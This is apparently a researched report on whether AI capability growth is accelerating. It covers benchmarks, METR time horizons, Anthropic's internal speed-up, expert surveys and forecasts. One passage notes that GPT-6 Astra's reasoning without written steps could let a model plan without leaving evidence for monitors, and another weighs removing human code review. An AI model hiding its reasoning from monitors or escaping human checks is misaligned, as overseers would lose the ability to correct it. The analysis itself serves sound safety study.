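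The main way around this is for models to learn from their own successful attempts, which works well when a computer can check the answer. In AI research, an agent can change training code and measure whether the model learns faster, whereas a biologist may have to wait weeks for a noisy result.

Researchers disagree about how much past progress depended on better data. In a 2025 essay that Cunningham and colleagues cite, Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really data progress, such as better filtering of text. Companies can probably make the gains from filtering only once. Designing practice problems for models may have much more room for improvement, and AI can help with it. Data therefore seems less likely than compute to stop the feedback loop within AI research itself.

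### Tasks that resist automation

When AI speeds up one part of a job, the slowest remaining part limits the overall pace. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If AI did 90% of research instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research could go at most ten times as fast. If AI did 99%, research could go at most a hundred times as fast.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude writes so much code at Anthropic that human review has already become the bottleneck. Companies could have AI review the code too, but they would then lose a human check on the systems they are least sure about.

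Some of these constraints are weakening. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance has fallen as agents have taken over the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding them. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion despite such bottlenecks. But there are no good data on which tasks will remain, and deciding what to work on could be one of them.

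AI may also be able to do a task but run out of good ideas sooner than people do. In a METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speed-up, but their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run on one heavily studied problem, so it is weak evidence about research in general. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a million agents would find a million times as much as one.

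Uneven ability could also produce a *growth spurt*, in which progress accelerates and then stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that take 50 days each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 days to 55. Another tenfold speedup saves only 4.5 more days. An observer who saw the first improvement could easily mistake it for the start of an explosion.

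### Long training runs

Adding researchers can't make a three-month training run finish immediately. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could improve a model after its main training, or train more efficiently to reach a given level of capability sooner. If efficiency triples, a company can repeat a three-month run in one month.

But companies usually spend such savings on training a stronger model, not on retraining the old one faster. For quicker cycles they would have to accept smaller models, and it is unclear how much they could gain before they needed another long training run. This limits the speed of an acceleration more than it limits whether one could begin.

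### Narrow acceleration

The feedback loop requires only that AI get better at improving AI. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help with AI research, from *broad* ones, which matter for the wider economy. AI could improve rapidly at software, mathematics and games but much more slowly at managing a company or running a biology laboratory.

Suppose a company's algorithmic efficiency doubles three times, first in 12 months, then in six, then in three. Its efficiency gains are accelerating, but if those doublings add eight, four and two points to some measure of practical ability, that ability still rises at a constant two-thirds of a point a month.

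This makes the calibration harder to interpret. Benchmarks favour tasks with answers that are easy to score, so a narrow acceleration could look like a general one on the ECI. A company could pass the 15% threshold without a comparable change in what its models do for most customers.

If AI progress accelerates only in narrow areas, society would have more time to deal with the effects on most jobs than with cyber attacks. But the acceleration might not stay narrow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a system built to raise benchmark scores could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning after release. Such a discovery would help most in the slow, messy fields that narrow progress had left behind.

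## Whether measured capabilities have risen smoothly or in jumps

The broadest measures of AI have risen steadily since 2024, though faster than before. Scores on particular tests have sometimes jumped. Some of those jumps reflect a real change in what models can do, and others come from how people score the test, which tasks they include, or which tools they give the model.

### Emergent abilities

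In 2022, many researchers thought language models gained abilities abruptly as they grew. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Typically, models did no better than chance up to a certain size and then did much better. If dangerous abilities arrived this way, a developer could test a small model, find nothing worrying and then train a larger one that was dangerous.

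Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that sudden gains in measured capabilities might result from how tests are scored, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Many tests give credit only for a completely correct answer. When the researchers switched to smoother measures, such as the probability a model gives to each correct piece of text, the same models improved gradually and predictably.

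Suppose a model must get all 20 steps of a task right. If its chance of success is the same at each step and independent of the other steps, its chance of completing the task is that per-step chance raised to the power of 20.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 1% |
| B | 86% | 5% |
| C | 92% | 19% |
| D | 98% | 67% |

Each model is six points more accurate per step than the one before, but the last improvement raises success on the whole task by 48 points. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With only 20 such tasks, model A would probably fail them all and score zero.

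This explanation is less reassuring for attacks than for exams. On AISI's simulated network, completed attacks rose from zero in ten attempts to three in ten, a real jump, although average progress rose by only six steps. But testers who give partial credit can see such a jump coming if they know the attack's steps.

Later work suggests that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, still describes abrupt gains on particular tasks as hard to predict from smaller models. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found that as models grow, they can get worse at hard questions while getting better at easy ones, and then better at hard questions while getting worse at easy ones. These changes cancel out in the overall score until both groups improve together. For example,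 if four models of increasing size scored 40, 50, 40 and 70 on the easy half of a test and 30, 20, 30 and 50 on the hard half, their averages would be 35, 35, 35 and 60. Someone who saw only the averages would be surprised by the last model. Wu and Lo use the separate curves to predict where the overall score will start to rise sharply.

Sudden gains on single tasks do happen, but better measurement makes some of them predictable. These gains don't show that a model can suddenly improve at everything, because showing that would require a broader measure.

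### The Epoch index

A large gain on a single benchmark barely changes the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scored 125.8 (March 2023), o1 scored 142.3 (December 2024), GPT-5 scored 150 (August 2025) and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 (September 2026).

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. That is about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of roughly 8 points a year. A later Epoch estimate, with data up to 1 September 2026, is 14 points a year since September 2024. The index therefore shows one change of pace in 2024 and fairly steady growth since.

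A model would have to score about 15 points above the index's trend line to be a year ahead of it. Astra was only one or two points above the line starting from GPT-5, which put it about a month ahead. Mythos Preview caused more alarm when it appeared, but Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was also close to the trend.

### METR's time horizons

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the length of task AI could complete half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. METR (2026) gives these doubling times:

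| Models released | Old tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth has been faster in recent years on both sets of tasks. But changing the tasks also made growth since 2023 look faster, even though the models were mostly the same. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

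Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. A model that can do the 2-minute tasks can therefore soon do the 30-minute ones, so its horizon rises quickly. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth around 2024, as the best models' horizons went from about 4 minutes (GPT-4) to 40 minutes (o1), but it can't explain the growth since then.

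METR's estimates became much less reliable in 2026 because the models began to pass nearly all of its tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Its January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of them. It estimated how long people would take on the rest.

Estimates had become very uncertain by the time of Claude Opus 4.6. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for Opus 4.5 only two and a half months earlier. At one doubling every 89 days, the horizon would have risen to about nine hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end would mean almost no progress since Opus 4.5, and the upper end would mean more than ten months' progress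 at that rate. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. In May, METR added an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos Preview, and METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that any value above 16 hours is unreliable.

Critics' other objections bear more on what the horizon means than on whether it has jumped. Marcus complains that 50% success is a low bar. He is right that it is a poor measure of reliability, but METR finds very similar growth at 80%. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects to the artificial tasks and to the small, biased sample of people whose completion times set the task lengths. If those people took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as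 it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. An error that grew with task length would distort the trend, and METR has the fewest measurements for the longest tasks.

Progress on real work could also be slower than progress on tidy tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside the companies to estimate that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that the task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend would predict. Although the tasks AI can do reliably are still short, progress on longer ones has been fast. OpenAI estimates that success on its two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October.

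METR responded to some of these problems in a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker where judgement mattered. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Broad progress in software can therefore continue smoothly while some research skills lag behind.

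### A step or a steeper slope

AISI tracks cyber skills separately. In a May 2026 post on the pace of autonomous cyber capability, it put the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon at 4.2 months and reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had exceeded the trend on AISI's own cyber tasks. These results could reflect a one-off jump, after which progress returns to its old rate, or the start of faster growth.

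It takes time to tell a sudden step from a lasting increase in the growth rate. Suppose an index normally rises 15 points a year. A sudden step of seven points puts it that far above the old line, and it stays there. If growth instead becomes 1.9 times as fast, the index is also about seven points above the old line after six months, but 13.5 points above it after a year. Defenders would have to wait for several later models to know which had happened, and faster growth would give them much less time.

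METR considered the same question during an 11-week investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), on the company's own version of the Epoch index. METR included several unreleased Anthropic models and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. This is stronger evidence of a feedback loop than Anthropic's judgement in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its progress.

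thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could fit a single step at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate afterwards. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out because they continue to pull away from the old trend. A mixed explanation also seems possible. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew the graph and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fitted quite well. That is an informal exercise with few data points, but it shows that a step and a steeper slope can occur together.

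Anthropic's acceleration is compatible with steady growth in Epoch's index because Epoch tracks the best public model from any company, whereas METR tracked one company and included models that the public can't use. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with the leaders. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but other inputs, such as staff and compute for experiments, could still have contributed.

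Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the evidence was proprietary and could have helped competitors. The 1.9 figure is therefore good evidence that scores at Anthropic are rising faster, but weaker evidence about why.

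### Crashing waves and rising tides

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) looked for jumps in AI's ability to do ordinary work. They distinguish a *crashing wave*, in which AI suddenly becomes able to do a narrow set of tasks, from a *rising tide*, in which it improves gradually on many tasks at once. They took more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government database of occupations and collected over 60,000 ratings of AI answers from workers experienced in those tasks.

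One way to tell a crashing wave from a rising tide is to compare AI performance on tasks of different lengths. In a crashing wave, AI would do well on tasks up to some length and badly on longer ones, and each improvement would let it do the next-longest group of tasks well. In a rising tide, its success rate would depend only weakly on task length and would improve at all lengths at once.

The study found broad, gradual improvement. Murray's *How will AI automation hit*, an account of the research for MIT Sloan, reports that success fell by only six or seven percentage points when a task was ten times as long. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the trend continues, success rates on most of these tasks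 will reach 88% to 97% by 2030, though the researchers treat this projection as an upper bound.

Success rates fall much faster with task length on METR's tasks. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon if that is 16 hours. On the type of curve METR fits, the model would then succeed only about 9% of the time on a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon. That is a drop of 41 percentage points from 50%, compared with six or seven in the MIT study.

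The MIT findings are nevertheless compatible with rapid improvement. If success falls by 6.5 percentage points for every tenfold increase in task length, a ten-point improvement multiplies the length at which AI succeeds half the time by about 35. Over five quarters, that length would double about every three months, even faster than METR's trend. This calculation assumes that success keeps falling at the same rate for much longer tasks, so it isn't a reliable forecast. But it shows that the same progress can appear as a gradual rise in success rates and as rapid growth in a time horizon.

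The standards of success also differ. METR uses software tasks that a computer can score, while in the MIT figures an answer succeeds if a worker considers it at least minimally sufficient without edits. The MIT approach covers far more of the economy, but an answer good enough for an office memo may not be good enough for medicine or law. Near-perfect answers would take several more years.

The study leaves out most of what the threat models are about. It covers only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, and the AI got all the information it needed. The tasks involved no laboratory work and no defender trying to stop the AI. The reported gains end in 2025, before Mythos Preview.

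An average over thousands of tasks can also hide a dangerous jump. If AI went from completely failing 60 of 6,000 tasks to doing all 60 perfectly, average success would rise by one percentage point. The study is good evidence that office workers will mostly see change coming, but much weaker evidence about a rare skill, such as finding flaws in industrial control systems.

### ARC-AGI-3

The largest recent leap was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026. People can solve all the puzzles, but the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gave the best AI score as 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on another, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

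The two Astra scores differ because of the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of what it has done and feeds it the next input. The foundation compares models using a standard harness that doesn't depend on which company made them. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage how much of the earlier game is included in Astra's input. The 37-point difference therefore comes from giving the same model better tools on the same day. Someone who compared 0.5% with 99.9% would wrongly attribute those 37 points to an improvement in the model's own ability.

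The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is harder to dismiss, because models clearly became much better at these puzzles in under six months. But the test doesn't show how far ahead of schedule this was, because there was no earlier trend to extend. The foundation released the test when even the best models scored almost nothing, so scores could rise very quickly once models learned to do the puzzles at all. Opus 5's score in July also shows that the gain came in at least two stages.

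Separating tools from models helps to explain progress, but an attacker can benefit from improvements in either. If a better harness lets an existing model finish an attack, the danger has increased, and a developer that tests only when it trains a new model could miss the change. Marcus suspects that much of the recent progress in coding came from such tools. Companies sometimes make the effects of tools and models hard to separate. OpenAI advertised that Astra completes web tasks 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did, but it credited the gain to the new model and an updated harness together.

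Astra's ability to reason without writing anything down is a better candidate for a jump in the model itself. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its 50% horizon for such reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the new estimate is right, Astra was about three years ahead of that forecast. The estimate is rough because Astra came close to solving the whole set of tasks, but AISI got a similar 30 minutes on mathematics alone.

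A jump in the ability to reason without written steps matters for loss of control because it would let a model plan more without leaving evidence for monitors to read. Such a jump would barely change a broad capability index. Anthropic's argument that its models are safe relies partly on their being poor at this kind of reasoning. The Astra result doesn't refute Anthropic's claim about its own models, because Astra is OpenAI's model.

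### Which jumps each measure can detect

A measure may detect one of the four kinds of jump described earlier and miss the others.

| Measure | Break from an earlier trend | Fast but steady growth | Small gain with a large effect | Surprise to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch index | Yes, if it affects many skills | Yes | No | Only after release |
| METR's time horizons | Yes, but poorly above 16 hours on the January tasks | Yes | No | Only after release |
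| AISI's cyber tests | Yes, for cyber skills | Yes | Partly, when a test requires a complete attack | Only once AISI publishes |
| MIT study | Yes, if it affects many text tasks | Yes | Partly, since workers judge whether an answer is usable | No |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Not yet, for lack of an earlier trend | Not yet, for lack of results | No | Only after release |
| Anthropic's internal index | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, if outsiders can see it |

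The evidence for fast, steady growth is the strongest, because several measures agree on it. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. The index's rise of 15 points a year therefore implies a doubling every four months, close to AISI's estimate. But the Epoch and METR measures are not fully independent, because some of the same models and similar kinds of software task influence both.

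Broad public measures show no sign of a jump that would put a model even a year ahead of trend. Astra may have made such a jump in a narrower skill, reasoning without writing out its steps, which would put it three years ahead. That is a large lead for a developer whose safeguards depend on this skill developing slowly.

Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026 that were still unavailable to the public when METR reported on them in November. Outsiders already knew that the company's progress had sped up, because one of its system cards had put the acceleration at about 1.7 times. thezvi notes that including the unreleased models raised the estimate to about 1.9 times.

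The measures are worst at detecting small gains that have large effects, and these jumps matter most for many threat models. To find one, testers have to include the barrier that the gain would overcome. AISI's network, for example, would need defenders who could notice an attack and respond.

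## What researchers and forecasters expect

Measurements can show only whether AI capabilities have already jumped, so many people rely on surveys of researchers and forecasters to judge what comes next. Most of these surveys ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and few ask how abruptly it will get there.

Suppose Ana and Ben both expect AI to match the best human researchers in January 2030, at 215 points on some capability index. Ana expects steady progress, while Ben expects slow progress and then a breakthrough.

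| Date | Ana's forecast | Ben's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 170 | 170 |
| January 2028 | 185 | 175 |
| January 2029 | 200 | 180 |
| December 2029 | 214 | 185 |
| January 2030 | 215 | 215 |

A survey that asked only for the date would show Ana and Ben in perfect agreement. But a government that started preparing when the index reached 185 would have two years in Ana's world and about a month in Ben's. Ben's world would also look safer for almost the whole period, because progress would be slower.

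### Surveys that ask for a date

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the fourth round. The researchers answered in December 2024, before most of the models discussed here existed.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. That date was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2047 in the 2023 round. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, however, the date was 2098. The two answers are hard to reconcile, since machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. It would be better to quote both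 dates, because AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis of an earlier round, found that the question about tasks, which produces the earlier date, gets far more publicity.

The same researchers gave an average estimate of about 18%, and a median of 10%, for the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. About 70% were substantially or extremely concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

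The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs a panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's April and May 2026 survey. FRI defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked the panel how likely it was that most of them would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and in which year they would agree if they did.

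The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will be developed and, assuming it is, a 50% chance that it arrives by 2050 and a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance that AGI will be developed, but their median arrival year was 2047. Someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%.

These dates are compatible with expecting an intelligence explosion much sooner, because AI could automate nearly all AI research while still failing FRI's test in law, management or teaching. FRI also asked respondents what a panel will agree on, which may differ from what respondents themselves believe. FRI corrected an earlier report on the panel, and the post *Introducing LEAP*, after a critic found an error in how FRI had presented answers to a similarly framed question.

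### Questions about speed

In the 2016 round of AI Impacts' survey, the median researcher gave a 20% chance that technological progress worldwide would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. Coverage of the latest round has focused on predicted dates and the risk of extinction, which don't show whether researchers expect a sharp jump.

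METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), a small pilot run with FRI, asked a more precise question about effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with better algorithms. It asked whether effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. If effective compute grew tenfold a year in those six years, it grew a millionfold in total. To match that in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year.

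The eight experts gave a median chance of 20%, and the ten superforecasters gave 8%. The test is demanding because the two-year period must end by the close of 2028. If growth stayed at its normal rate until the middle of that year, it would then have to become nine times as fast to make up the difference. Someone who expects an explosion in 2029 could therefore reasonably answer 5%.

METR also asked both groups what would change their estimates. Asked to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their estimate to 18%, while the experts' hardly moved, at 20.5%. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

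The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about how faster AI progress would affect the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained when both groups assumed that progress had become three or even ten times as fast, because superforecasters expected physical limits and human intervention to make such events less likely. This suggests that more evidence about AI research alone won't resolve the disagreement. With only 18 participants, though, the exact percentages deserve little weight.

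### Interviews about automated AI research

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left one, nine were at universities, and the rest worked at other companies or non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 respondents named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The most common reason was that it would make other dangers worse. One said, "It just speeds up other threat models." Seventeen worried that regulation and human understanding would fall behind.

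Sixteen of the 25 researchers expressed doubts about explosive growth on technical grounds, including at least 11 of the 20 who considered automated research a severe risk. Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit. Fifteen distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas, and they often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Still, only two clearly dismissed the possibility of AI recursively improving itself.

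Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would need a conceptual breakthrough. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce ideas that change a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such ideas in advance.

This split may reflect what people see at work. Company researchers can watch one model succeed where the last one failed, and several said their managers encouraged discussion of self-improving AI. One participant said that people who raise the subject in universities risk looking like crackpots. But people who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, so they may have held their views before they arrived.

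Half of the 20 participants with a clear view expected companies to keep models internal if they can do AI research, and a fifth expected companies to release them publicly. If the larger group is right, capability jumps that surprise only people outside the companies will become more likely.

### AI 2027 and other individual forecasts

The best-known individual forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond human level during 2027, mainly because AI systems take over AI research.

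Early in 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland judged that the quantities they could measure had moved in 2025 at about two-thirds of the pace the scenario predicted. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that both men moved their expected dates for AGI later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The AI Futures Project attributed the move to earlier dates partly to METR's revised time horizons and to new models that continued the fast trend. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need to automate coding, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

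In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* described the group's forecast dates as only slightly earlier than before. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world.

METR then published its estimate that Anthropic's progress had become about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development. They calculated that AI was already making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario.

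This comparison deserves some caution, partly because it concerns only one company. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a figure between 1.3 and 3 times, and at 1.3 AI's contribution would be far below 1.7. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors. Being ahead of the scenario on the speed-up also doesn't rule out being behind on other parts of it.

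In May 2026, before METR's estimate, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a roughly 60% chance that AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. After that milestone, progress would keep speeding up only if the returns to research effort were above 1.

The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, doesn't think language models will lead to human-level intelligence. He argues that learning from text gives a system too little understanding of the physical world, and that AI needs to learn how the world behaves and plan with that knowledge. The psychologist Gary Marcus has long argued that these models are unreliable when a problem differs from their training data. In September 2026, he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

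Both are objections to a near date more than to a jump. If LeCun is right that AI needs a different method, the data centres that companies have built for language models would become an overhang, which could make progress more abrupt when it came. His view may be fairly common. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and 52% thought that AGI required a fundamental discovery. In the same poll, 26% said that self-improving AI already existed and 35% that it was three to 25 years away, so the respondents probably didn't all mean the same thing by the term.

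### The record so far

Experts have recently tended to underestimate progress. In its spring survey, FRI asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for Mythos Preview.

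The experts' forecast implies a doubling about every seven months, close to METR's trend since 2019. If they had used the more recent doubling time of four months, they would have predicted over six hours. They seem to have relied on the long-run average after the pace had changed.

In AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, the expected date for machines to outperform people at every task moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024. It moved earlier in each of the three rounds after the first. A group that used its evidence well would sometimes be too early and sometimes too late, so this pattern suggests that the researchers were slow to react, although different people answered each time.

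Enthusiasts, including some outside the AI Futures Project, made the opposite mistake in 2025. Only one of the forecasters in *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* moved to an earlier date that year, but everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier one. These forecasters follow much of the same evidence, especially METR's time horizons, so ten of them changing their minds together is much weaker evidence than ten independent judgements.

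None of this is strong evidence of who is good at predicting jumps. The forecasts that can be checked so far mostly concern steady growth, where extending the current trend helps. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions. Forecasters can learn from many past elections and wars when answering such questions. METR's question about a threefold acceleration is a better test, but it may not be resolved until the end of 2028.

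### Who answers, and who pays them

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts contacted for its latest survey didn't respond. This would bias the results only if those who responded think differently from those who didn't. In the 2023 round, Korzekwa and his colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates. That makes bias by age or country of work less likely, but it doesn't rule out that worried researchers were keener to answer. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably has too few researchers from leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the conferences it draws names from. The survey may therefore miss people who have seen the strongest unreleased models.

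Field and colleagues' sample probably leans the other way. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25. They found some by searching for papers that used terms such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Although they deliberately looked for dissenters, people who dismiss the subject had little reason to agree to an hour-long interview. Their 80% figure is good evidence that serious researchers worry about automated research, but not that 80% of all AI researchers do.

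Money could also bias the answers. The paper by Chan and colleagues that warns of an intelligence explosion lists OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and Clark among its authors. Their companies gain if investors believe that AI will soon be immensely powerful. However, the paper also describes an explosion as far from certain. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the paper calls for mandatory incident reports and ways to pause some AI work. Those measures would restrict the companies that pay some of its authors, so salesmanship alone is a less convincing explanation.

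In a series of interviews about AI risk, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Sceptics have conflicts of interest too. LeCun has started a company to develop the kind of AI that he says should replace language models, and an academic who has spent years criticising the field's promises would find it awkward to say that this one is coming true.

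## The view of AI as a normal technology, and objections to the threat models

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will take decades to put AI to use, even after it matches human experts. If they are right, forecasts of when AI will reach that level matter less. They expect AI to change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, and about as gradually. They also think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

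The word "normal" has caused a lot of confusion. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor explained that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls it "just the wrong word" if systems close to AGI arrive within a few decades. These are fair complaints about the label, but they don't address the claims about speed and control.

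### From invention to wider change

Narayanan's slides *AI as Normal Technology* include an example of each stage between an invention and its effects. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use the editor to make simple apps. Finally, people adapt, perhaps to a world where everyone has custom software. A sudden advance in methods need not speed up the later stages. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such an advance could happen, and say their argument about impact would hold "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up".

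"AI as Normal Technology" uses the electric motor as its main precedent for slow adoption. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely showed up in productivity figures. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines, which also required them to hire and train people differently.

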